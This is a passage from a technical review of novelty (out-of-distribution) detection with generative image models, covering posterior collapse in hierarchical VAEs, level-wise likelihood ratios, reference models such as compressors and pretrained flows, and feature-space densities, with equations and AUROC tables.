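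$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*(x)}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z_{>k} \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\right)\right] = I_q(x; z_{>k}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z_{>k})\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\right)$$

The mutual information $I_q(x; z_{>k})$ measures how much information a code carries about its image, and it is zero when every image has the same distribution of codes. The remaining divergence measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from the prior. Neither quantity can be negative, so training can lower the KL penalty by removing information from the upper levels. The reconstruction term does not prevent this if the lower levels can rebuild the image on their own.

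Li and colleagues' conclusion that maximising the ELBO works against the mutual information is too strong, because the upper levels also affect the KL terms of the levels below. If $z_2$ encodes that a picture shows a shoe, the conditional prior can predict $z_1$ better, and the divergence at the lowest level falls. Information in an upper level survives training if it removes at least as many bits from the levels below as it adds at its own level. A level collapses when the model has not learned to achieve this reduction.

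### Empty levels in deep models

Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context*, found that top-down inference had not solved the problem, although many researchers believed it had. They trained four top-down models on MNIST digits, with 4 to 10 levels and about the same number of parameters, and counted a latent number as active if its inferred mean varied noticeably from one test image to another. The active share fell from 38% to 34% as the total rose from 490 to 1,225. The likelihood still improved, so a good likelihood does not show that a model uses its levels.

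They trained a 29-level model on CIFAR-10 with about 105,000 latent dimensions, of which 7% were active. They rebuilt test images by inferring only the top few levels and drawing the rest from the prior, as the level-$k$ bound does. The top five levels carried almost no information about the image, so a level-$k$ score that relied on them would have almost none to use. Reconstructions became reasonable only once they inferred between five and ten levels.

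To keep the top level from collapsing, they compute it with a fixed formula. It takes the low-frequency part of the image's discrete cosine transform (the transform used in JPEG compression), which for a CIFAR-10 picture amounts to a blurred thumbnail of 108 numbers. The top level alone then gave reasonable reconstructions, and the active share of all latent numbers rose to 11%. *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (Kuzina and Tomczak, 2024) instead builds the prior from the model's own approximate posteriors, and also reports better use of the latent space. Both papers aim at better generative models. A thumbnail is informative, but it records layout and colour more than an object's identity, so its value for detecting novelty is uncertain.

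### What a collapsed level does to the score

Li and colleagues rewrite the likelihood ratio to show where collapse does its damage. The ELBO and the level-$k$ bound infer the upper levels in the same way, so the contribution of those levels cancels. If the encoder is also accurate, the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k} \mid x)}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,\|\,q(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k}, x)\right)\right]$$

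This is the distance between the lower-level details that the model predicts from the upper levels and those that the encoder infers from the image. (Li and colleagues leave $x$ out of the last distribution, but that distribution has to depend on the image.) The assumption that the encoder is accurate is least likely to hold for novel images. The likelihood regret of Xiao and colleagues relies on the encoder fitting novel images worse than familiar ones.

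Suppose now that the upper levels have collapsed. The encoder's distribution $q(z_{>k} \mid x)$ equals the prior, so the model draws all its latent variables without regard to the image, and the level-$k$ bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\!\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right]$$

Each "reconstruction" is then a random picture from the model. Li and colleagues show this in a five-level model trained on clothing. When they inferred only the top one or two levels, the reconstructions were almost all the same T-shirt-like shape, whether the input was a garment or a handwritten digit. The lower-level details predicted from these top levels are wrong for both kinds of input, so both receive a high score.

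The scores are not identical, because $x$ still appears in the formula. But the remaining difference depends on how far the image's pixels are from those of a typical random picture and how well the full model encodes the image. Smoothness and contrast affect both, so the score loses the object-level information it was meant to isolate.

### Making every level rebuild the image

Adding more connections between the latent variables themselves is not a good cure, Li and colleagues argue, because it mixes levels of abstraction and spoils the hierarchy. They change the objective instead. Write $R_k(x)$ for the reconstruction term when the model infers only the levels above $k$ and draws the rest from the conditional prior:

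$$R_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k} \mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k} \mid x)}\!\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right]$$

The ordinary ELBO uses only $R_0$. Their informative loss, which training maximises despite its name, averages over all $L$ starting points:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} R_k(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The justification is again mutual information. The information the upper levels carry about the image equals the entropy of the images, which training cannot change, minus the uncertainty that remains once the upper levels are known. Raising $R_k$ reduces that uncertainty and so increases the information. Training now penalizes an empty top level, because it makes $R_{L-1}$ very low. The method does not alter the network, so it works with either direction of inference.

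A little algebra shows a further effect. The loss equals the ELBO minus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \left(R_0(x) - R_k(x)\right)$$

The likelihood ratio equals the same difference, $R_0 - R_k$, minus the KL divergence of the $k$ lowest levels. The informative loss therefore trains the model to keep the main part of the score small on familiar images, while novel images get no such training. This could improve detection even in a model whose levels had never collapsed.

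### A weighted sum over the levels

An operator still has to choose $k$. If $k$ is too low, the model rebuilds everything well and every score is small. If it is too high, the model rebuilds everything badly. The adaptive score of Li and colleagues combines all the levels:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_{\mathrm{ada}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \frac{R_k(x)}{R_{k-1}(x)} \left(\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) - \mathrm{LLR}^{>k-1}(x)\right)$$

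Each bracket is the increase in the score when the model stops inferring one more level. (For $k=1$ it is $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$, since $\mathrm{LLR}^{>0}$ is zero.) The weight is the factor by which the reconstruction error rises at that step. Without the weights, the brackets would add up to $\mathrm{LLR}^{>L-1}$, the score at the top level.

The table below shows this calculation for three images in a three-level model. All the numbers are invented. The number of bits needed to rebuild the image is $-R_k$.

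| Invented image | Cost, all levels inferred | Cost, $z_1$ from prior | Cost, $z_1$ and $z_2$ from prior | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, familiar | 200 | 300 | 360 | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Smooth, novel | 150 | 240 | 720 | 30 | 480 | 1,398 |
| Busy, familiar | 500 | 600 | 1,080 | 30 | 480 | 846 |

For the novel image, the weights are 240/150 = 1.6 and 720/240 = 3, so the adaptive score is 1.6 × 30 + 3 × 450 = 1,398. $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$ is the same for all the images. $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ separates the novel image from the simple familiar one, but it is the same for the novel image and the busy familiar one. The adaptive score correctly separates those two.

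It does so for a questionable reason. The novel image had a low reconstruction error to begin with, so the same absolute increase in error is a larger factor. The weights thus bring back the pixel likelihood that the subtraction of Havtorn and colleagues had cancelled, which here raises the score of smooth images. This helps when the novel images are smoother than the familiar ones, as with house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, but it would push the ranking the wrong way if the novel images were busier.

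### Better on house numbers, no better on digits

Li and colleagues trained models with the informative loss on FashionMNIST clothing and on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO, three levels | 55.3% | 49.9% |
| $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$, three levels | 97.5% | 68.4% |
| $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$, three levels | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| Adaptive, three levels | 97.0% | 92.6% |
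| Adaptive, five levels | 98.0% | 94.2% |

The best earlier ratio on house numbers, from Havtorn and colleagues, reached 89.1% with a ten-level BIVA. A three-level model with the new loss beat it. At a threshold that caught 80% of the house numbers, the three-level model wrongly flagged 11% of the photographs, compared with 17% for the BIVA. On digits, the adaptive score reached 98.0% with five levels, below the 98.4% for the ratio of Havtorn and colleagues and the 98.8% for likelihood regret.

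The fairest test of the loss compares different models using the same score. With $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$, the informative model detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.0%, while three conventionally trained models (a plain hierarchical VAE, a top-down one and a BIVA) ranged from 75.2% to 86.3%. On digits, the informative model reached 97.4%, slightly below the best of the other three at 97.6%. The loss evidently helps on colour photographs, where there was more room for improvement.

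It is less clear whether the informative loss helps by curing collapse. The evidence that it cures collapse is mostly visual: in five-level models, reconstructions from the top levels still resembled the input after training with the informative loss, but not after ordinary training. But the ELBO also changed, ranking house numbers and photographs at chance, whereas the plain model of Havtorn and colleagues got the order badly wrong, at 8.3%. In a three-level model, the informative loss gives the ordinary reconstruction term only a third of its usual weight, which may weaken the influence of pixel detail throughout.

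The adaptive score adds little to this. In the five-level CIFAR-10 model, the four fixed choices of $k$ gave AUROCs between 92.7% and 95.8%, and the adaptive score gave 94.2%. It removes the need to choose a level, but here its AUROC was 1.6 points below that of the best fixed choice. Li and colleagues also tested novel faces, scenes and flowers, and every model did much worse on them.

### Dividing a fixed number of latent dimensions

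The informative model also rebuilt novel images more clearly from its top levels, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. This helps only up to a point, because a top level that rebuilt a house number as faithfully as a photograph of a horse could not show which image was novel. The top levels should therefore hold some of the information about an image, but not all of it. Williamson and colleagues look for the right amount by changing the sizes of the levels without changing the training objective.

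They fix the total number of latent dimensions $b$ and the number of levels $N$, and they make each level a constant fraction $r$ of the size of the one below. The sizes then form a geometric series, and level $i$ gets

$$l_i = b \cdot \frac{(1-r)\,r^{\,i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

With $b = 32$, $N = 3$ and $r = 0.5$, for example, the formula gives 18.3, 9.1 and 4.6, which are rounded to 18, 9 and 5. A small $r$ makes the top level tiny, and $r = 1$ makes all levels the same size.

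Williamson and colleagues offer a proof that a best ratio $r^*$ exists. They assume that each level contributes $f(l_i)$ to detection, where $f$ is an unknown continuous function of the level's size. The sum of these contributions is bounded and continuous in $r$, and they rely on the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. Their interval excludes $r = 0$, so it is not closed and the theorem does not apply as written. The proof can be repaired because they also assume that $f$ has a limit as a level shrinks to nothing. But the maximum may then lie at $r = 0$, where the lowest level takes every dimension and no hierarchy remains.

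Even when repaired, the result shows only that some ratio is at least as good as the others. It doesn't identify that ratio, or show that it is unique or that the choice matters much. The assumptions are also odd for a hierarchy, since they treat a dimension the same way at every level. If $f$ had diminishing returns at all sizes, the sum would be largest with levels of equal size, but in the experiments roughly equal levels did worse than the best geometric ones.

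The case for tuning $r$ therefore rests on those experiments. Williamson and colleagues trained three-level models with ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, as well as five layouts that did not shrink steadily, and judged each by how well $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$ detected the novel collections. The best ratios were:

| Training images | Best ratio | Sizes of $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.75 | 14, 10, 8 |
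| MNIST | 0.5 | 18, 9, 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 170, 43, 11 |

For each training collection, one ratio was best against nearly all the novel collections, so an operator may be able to choose a ratio without knowing which novel images will appear. Only four ratios were tried, so the optima are rough. The best value for FashionMNIST was the largest of the four, and detection was still improving as $r$ approached it, so the true optimum may be higher. On easy novel sets such as Omniglot, the choice of ratio hardly mattered.

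It is unclear whether the reported sizes are counts of channels or of latent dimensions. Williamson and colleagues say they took their budgets from Havtorn and colleagues, and they give 32 for grey-scale images, but $z_1$ alone has 1,568 numbers in the earlier clothing model. Since 1,568 is 8 × 14 × 14, the 32 looks like a count of channels: 8 at each of 196 positions in $z_1$, then 16 and 8 in the levels above. If the new models kept that grid, the number of latent dimensions falls far more steeply than a ratio of 0.75 suggests. If they did not, they are much smaller than the models they are meant to improve on. Either way, one can't apply the ratios directly to another architecture. (The stated budget for CIFAR-10 is 228, but the sizes add up to 224, which also fits the formula.)

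Their estimates of the mutual information between the image and the top level at each ratio are more instructive. At $r = 0.1$ the mutual information was low and detection was worst, as the collapse argument predicts. But it kept rising with $r$ after detection stopped improving. On CIFAR-10 it rose steeply up to $r = 0.75$, although detection was best at 0.25. The estimates use the ELBO in place of the true log-likelihood, so their trend is more reliable than their values. If the trend is right, a top level can carry too much information for good detection, as well as too little.

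As noted earlier, Williamson and colleagues mistakenly swap the levels that $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ draws from the prior, which affects how to read the score. They take a large ratio to mean that the high-level variables carry distinctive information, whereas in the original it means that these variables fail to predict the lower ones. The mistake may be only in the text, since the caption to their reconstructions correctly describes only $z_3$ as inferred from the image.

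### Fitting the prior to the codes

Other researchers work on the second part of the KL divergence, the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Even when an upper level is informative, the simple Gaussian prior can describe its codes badly. *Resultant* argues that such a prior can be so broad that it also covers the codes of novel images, which then have only a small divergence. It proposes replacing the prior in the KL term with a distribution that fits the codes of familiar images more closely.

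The energy-based prior in *Learning Joint Latent Space EBM Prior Model for Multi-layer Generator* also narrows the mismatch. It uses a small network, the energy function, that assigns low energy to codes typical of the training images. Its AUROC on house numbers is 92.7%, about the same as with the informative loss. The plain bounds $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ gained only 0.4 to 2.1 points at every $k$, so the better prior helped much only after the subtraction.

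Cui and Han (2024), in *Learning Latent Space Hierarchical EBM Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to a 30-level NVAE, which is a top-down model. They trained the energy function in several steps, each of which only has to remove a little added noise, and used the energy of the top levels' codes as the novelty score. A model trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers better as they restricted the score to higher levels. Detection improved further when they drew the lower levels from the prior and used a sampling procedure to adjust all the codes together before scoring them. This suggests that the top levels of a deep top-down model can be useful, although Kuzina and Tomczak found that those of their own 29-level model held almost no information. The two models have different architectures, and a network trained on the codes may detect faint differences that do not show in a reconstruction.

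A result from small models challenges the premise that a VAE needs informative upper levels to detect novel images. In *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) score an image by a few summary statistics that a VAE computes while estimating the likelihood, rather than by the likelihood itself. Using small, simple VAEs with poor likelihood estimates, they report better detection than any other VAE-based method. This also weakens the suggestion by Havtorn and colleagues that models with better likelihoods would be better detectors.

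## The view that separation needs a reference from outside the training set

Scoring an image by a model's upper levels assumes that the model has separated what all photographs share from what only its training photographs show. The rival view is that a model of one collection cannot make this separation. Smooth surfaces and horses both recur in CIFAR-10, and only a comparison with something outside the collection can show that smooth surfaces also occur in pictures of house numbers while horses do not.

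The usual way to make the comparison is to train or borrow a second model, the background model, which captures generic image statistics, and subtract its log-likelihood:

$$R(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

Here $p$ is the model of the familiar images and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. $R$ measures how much better the specialised model predicts an image than the generic one does, so a low value marks the image as novel. (In the level-$k$ ratio, a high value does.)

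Plain likelihood also contains an implicit reference. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if novel inputs follow a uniform distribution. This is because the best test between two known distributions thresholds the ratio of their densities, and dividing by a constant density leaves the ranking unchanged. But pixels drawn uniformly at random make pure noise, the one kind of novel image that likelihood detects perfectly. House numbers are not noise, so the uniform distribution is the wrong reference for detecting them.

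### What the subtraction removes

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the benefit of a ratio with a standard identity. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the incoming images, familiar or not. Adding and subtracting the log-density of $Q$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average number of bits that a perfect model of $Q$ would need per image, so it depends only on the images. The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the images. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they presumably have lower entropy. If the difference in entropy exceeds the difference in divergence, house numbers get the higher average likelihood, even from a perfect model of CIFAR-10.

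The detector fails on most pairs of novel and familiar images if the novel images have a higher average log-likelihood and the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread around each. Let $\mu$ be this gap, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the two variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$.

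Applying the identity to both models and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[R(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)$$

and the entropy has cancelled. The average ratio is about $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for familiar images, since $p$ fits them well. Novel images score lower if the reference fits them about as well as it fits the familiar ones, or better, which is the condition that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem state.

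A reference removes the entropy only to the extent that it predicts the incoming images well. A uniform reference, for example, assigns 8 bits to each of the $d$ values of every image, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $8d - H(Q)$. The entropy therefore remains, and the ratio ranks images exactly as plain likelihood does. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments to measure the two terms, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem.

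### Noised copies of the training images

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the problem in bacterial DNA. They trained a recurrent network on 250-letter fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and used classes discovered later as the novel ones. The likelihood detected the novel classes with an AUROC of only 62.6%, because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C letters in a fragment, a crude background statistic that can be the same in unrelated bacteria.

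Their remedy treats an input as two independent parts, a background $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that carries the patterns specific to the training data. The ratio then splits in two:

$$R(x) = \left[\log p(x_B) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_B)\right] + \left[\log p(x_S) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_S)\right]$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the semantic part remains. Ren and colleagues get such a reference by training a second copy of the network on corrupted training data. At each position, they replace the value with a different random one with a fixed probability, usually 10 to 20%. The corruption should destroy objects, or motifs in DNA, while leaving the overall statistics learnable. Some versions also penalise large network weights.

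On DNA the ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%. On images, with PixelCNN++, the gains were much larger. For a model trained on clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 8.9% to 97.3%, and to 99.4% with the weight penalty. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 9.5% to 93.1%, with a standard error of about three points over ten training runs. Maps of each pixel's contribution support the explanation, at least for the grey-scale images. The black background accounted for most of the likelihood of both clothing and digits, while the ratio came mainly from the garment or digit itself.

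This reference is trained without outside images, but the choice of noise brings in outside knowledge. Ren and colleagues tuned the noise rate by testing detection on another set of novel images. They used grey-scale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model and notMNIST letters for the clothing model.

### A file compressor as the reference

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) first showed that likelihood closely follows an image's size under lossless compression, which needs no training or tuning. They averaged random noise images over increasingly large blocks, and the likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the images became simpler. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was −0.90 or stronger. In detecting house numbers,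 the Glow did hardly better than compressed size alone, with an AUROC of 8.3% against 7.7%, both far below the 50% expected by chance.

Their score subtracts one from the other:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and $L(x)$ the compressed size. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so $S$ is the likelihood ratio with its sign reversed, and a high $S$ means novel. Serrà and colleagues read it as a Bayesian comparison between a universal model of images and a specialised one. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also corrects for complexity, but in diffusion models and without a compressor. It reports that complexity strongly affects the parts of the bound that concern low noise levels, and it builds its ratio from evaluations of a single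 model's bound at various noise levels.

With Glow and the FLIF compressor, Serrà and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.0% on house numbers, 93.1% on traffic signs and 86.3% on celebrity faces. The result depends strongly on the compressor, however:

| Compressor (Glow model) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Clothing against digits |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| JPEG2000 | 97.4% | 49.3% |
| FLIF | 95.0% | 99.7% |

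JPEG2000 was the best choice for house numbers and no better than chance for digits. (Two of their other tables label the 95.0% as a PNG result, which looks like a mistake.)

These figures also favour the detector, because Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training images as the familiar set and compared them with test images from elsewhere. A model usually fits its training images slightly better than new images of the same kind. In their own control, which treated CIFAR-10's test images as the novel set, the Glow score gave an AUROC of 61.8%, where a fair comparison would give 50%. Schirrmeister and colleagues confirmed the procedure in correspondence with Serrà's group and said the published figures were not comparable with other work.

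Schirrmeister and colleagues then rebuilt the method with PNG, scored test images, and got 75.4% on SVHN and 83.6% on LSUN scenes. The SVHN figure is far below the headline 95.0%, but only about three points below the 78.7% that Serrà and colleagues report for PNG. Most of the gap from 95.0% therefore probably comes from the compressor, not the training images. The two groups' flows also differed, and a FLIF result on test images would be needed to settle the question.

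### A flow trained on a million general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed a reference that matches the specialised model as closely as possible. They trained a Glow on a million of the Tiny Images as the reference, then fine-tuned a copy of it on CIFAR-10 as the specialised model. Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from the other's removes most of the large raw likelihood gap between photographs and house numbers.

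The table gives the AUROC for models of CIFAR-10 with different references. Every figure uses test images and averages three training runs.

| Reference | Glow: SVHN | Glow: LSUN | PixelCNN++: SVHN | PixelCNN++: LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 69.3% | 12.6% | 74.8% |
| PNG | 75.4% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 87.6% |
| Glow on Tiny Images | 93.9% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images | 16.6% | 16.8% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

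The Tiny Images ratio beats PNG on both collections. It also beats the flow's final-scale score $c_3$, by one point on SVHN and six on LSUN. On SVHN it does about as well as the noised reference of Ren and colleagues, since the difference is smaller than the standard error of their result.

Subtracting a PixelCNN++ from a Glow fails, with an AUROC near 17%, even though both references trained on the same pictures. PixelCNN++ compresses CIFAR-10 far better than Glow does but has a smaller advantage on house numbers, so the subtraction penalises the familiar photographs most. This breaks the condition that the reference fit novel images about as well as familiar ones. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that the two models should share an architecture so that their biases cancel. However, subtracting a Glow from a PixelCNN++ works as well as using a matched pair, so a shared architecture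 is safe but not required.

A good reference should also not worsen detection where likelihood already works. For a Glow trained on house numbers, plain likelihood detects CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.3%. Subtracting the PNG reference lowers this to 74.4%, while subtracting the Tiny Images Glow reference raises it to 100%.

Combining the ratio with the final scale works worse than using either alone. The difference between the two Glows' $c_3$ terms gave 83.6% on SVHN and 75.1% on LSUN. If generic statistics are mainly in the finer scales, as Schirrmeister and colleagues believe, the reference has little to correct at the last scale.

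In their test on brain scans, they treated three of the four types of scan as novel. The Tiny Images ratio raised the AUROC from 53.3% to 68.3%, although Tiny Images are ordinary photographs. A closer reference, trained on all four types of scan, gave 78.3%, but an operator facing unknown inputs could not train a reference on the novel types.

### Training against general images

The general images can also enter the training of the specialised model. Schirrmeister and colleagues mix Tiny Images into the fine-tuning and add an outlier loss for each such image $x_g$:

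$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_g) - \log p(x_g)}{T}\right)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the specialised model gives a general image a much lower likelihood than the reference does, so training lowers the likelihood of general images while the ordinary objective raises the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images. This is the loss of a binary classifier based on the likelihood ratio, scaled by $T$.

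Schirrmeister and colleagues set $T = 1000$ and $\lambda = 6000$ after a brief manual search. With that $T$, the loss fades only once the two log-likelihoods differ by several thousand nats. The reversed gap between photographs and house numbers is about 2,300 nats, so minimizing the loss requires a separation large enough to outweigh the generic statistics. The loss can push some likelihoods so close to zero that their logarithm overflows. They drop such images from the batch, and skip the whole batch if this would remove more than three quarters of it.

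| Score (Glow on CIFAR-10) | SVHN, no outlier loss | SVHN, with it | LSUN, no outlier loss | LSUN, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 8.8% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 94.9% |
| $c_3$ | 92.9% | 96.4% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| Tiny Images ratio | 93.9% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 94.1% |

The most striking change is in the first row, where the plain likelihood of the whole image works after this training. The choice between it, the last scale and the ratio now matters little. Training the reference with the reverse loss as well, so that it gives CIFAR-10 images low likelihood, raised the ratio's scores to 99.0% and 95.8%. An older loss, which requires only a fixed margin between familiar and general images, was less stable and gave 84.2% and 82.0% with the full likelihood.

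Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained against house numbers alone did not learn to reject celebrity faces. Training against a million varied pictures does generalise to faces, where the ratio reached 96.1%. The breadth of the outside collection therefore seems to matter, although the two experiments also used different flows and losses. The method loses one attraction of generative models, that they need no examples of unfamiliar images.

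### Densities on pretrained features

Outside knowledge can also come from the features given to the density model. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP flow to the 1,792 features it computes for each image. Flows trained on the features of house numbers or celebrity faces detected the other collections with an AUROC close to 100%. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features ranked house numbers correctly on average, but its AUROC was only 73%, well below that of the Tiny Images ratio. Because the features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues argue that high dimension alone cannot explain the original failure.

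Ding and colleagues tried this at a larger scale, with ImageNet as the familiar collection and diffusion models instead of flows. A diffusion model can also give a likelihood, by integrating along the smooth path that carries an input to noise. A model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but a model trained on the features of a small classifier did not. They then compared encoders trained without labels, and compared the diffusion likelihood with the distance to the nearest stored familiar features. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four novel collections.

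| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 63.8% | 66.6% |
| DINO | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 93.2% | 93.1% |

The choice of encoder changes the result by almost 30 points and the choice of detector by less than three. MAE and DINO share an architecture and were trained on the same images, so the 23-point gap between them comes from the training task. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, which plausibly leaves more pixel-level detail in its features. On iNaturalist's plants and animals, detection using the likelihood of MAE features was worse than chance, at 41.4%, while DINOv2 features gave 99.3%. Moving from pixels to features therefore fixes the reversal only if the features already separate the right things.

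Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion with 59 combinations of encoder and task, in both vision and language. Their simplest detector fits a single Gaussian to the features $z$ of the familiar inputs and scores a new input by its distance from the centre:

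$$S(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the familiar features. Up to a constant and a factor of two, this is the negative log-density of the Gaussian. Their second detector trains a small diffusion model on the same features and checks whether the slope and curvature of the log-density around an input have their usual relation. With small or older encoders, either detector could win, depending on the dataset. With the largest ones, both did well and the difference between them became negligible.

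Practical systems have adopted this approach. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a RealNVP-style flow to the features of a frozen classifier, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits flows and mixtures of Gaussians to the features of large pretrained networks. Kim's bank of familiar images, which controls how much noise each input receives, also stores pretrained features.

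If a single Gaussian is enough, the separation comes mostly from the encoder, not from the generative model as researchers once expected. But the encoder's training set may have contained the supposedly novel objects. A network that learned to tell digits from horses during pretraining can separate them easily, and the detector then measures whether an image is new to the task, not whether it is new to the system.

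### The reply from those who score by level

Havtorn and colleagues object that each of these references builds in a guess about what novel images will look like. The noise that Ren and colleagues add requires knowing which statistics confuse the model, and tuning against a known novel set. No compressor is best for every kind of novel image, so choosing one puts prior knowledge into the detector. Using examples of outliers does so more explicitly. They argue that such guesses might impair detection of inputs nobody anticipated.

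Several results count against relying on an outside reference. JPEG2000 works as a reference on house numbers but fails on digits, PNG worsens a detector that already worked, and the best reference for brain scans had been trained on the novel scans. Outside references are also a practical problem for anyone using VAEs, because Xiao and colleagues found that ratios against a background model or compressor work much less well for VAEs than for flows and autoregressive models.

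Removing the entropy doesn't require an outside reference either. The image's log-likelihood cancels in the level-$k$ ratio and in likelihood regret, which removes the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem count likelihood regret among the methods that control for entropy, even though both of its terms come from one model of one collection. An outside reference adds evidence about which regularities other images share.

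Scores by level also need that information, and they get it from the design of the network. Their use rests on the assumption that generic content settles in the lower levels and novelty appears in the upper ones, and someone must choose how many levels to discard. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that training likelihood does not determine how a model treats foreign images, and their proof applies to these models as well. Some assumption about novelty is therefore unavoidable, and an explicit reference has the advantage that one can inspect it, replace it or test it against others. Schirrmeister and colleagues add that a broad reference needs training only once and can then serve any familiar collection within its range.

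Users of pretrained features face the same choice when they pick an encoder, because one suited to one kind of shift may miss another. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses several encoders and fits a diffusion model to the features of each. It converts every log-likelihood into a p-value by comparing it with those of familiar images, and flags an image if the smallest p-value falls below a joint threshold. The method still depends on the choice of encoders, because it misses a novel image whose features look ordinary in all of them.

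## The view that the fault lies in the density itself

Background models, pretrained features and upper levels all replace the likelihood of an image with some other density. Two papers disagree about whether density is the right thing to threshold. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that low density is the right sign of novelty and that trained models estimate it wrongly. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even an exact density is the wrong thing to threshold. If Le Lan and Dinh are right, the final-scale score also needs a defence, because it is a density.

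### A good model can be badly wrong about foreign images

Zhang and colleagues assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. The true density of house numbers is then zero, so a model that gives them high density has made an estimation error. Zhang and colleagues need to explain how a model can make such a large error and still fit well.

Their example has a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images and spreads it evenly. Each foreign image then has a probability of one in a million, and each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. Every foreign image is more probable than every familiar one, but the average log-likelihood of familiar images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is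 enough, the fall is 0.0001 nats, and only one generated image in 10,000 is foreign.

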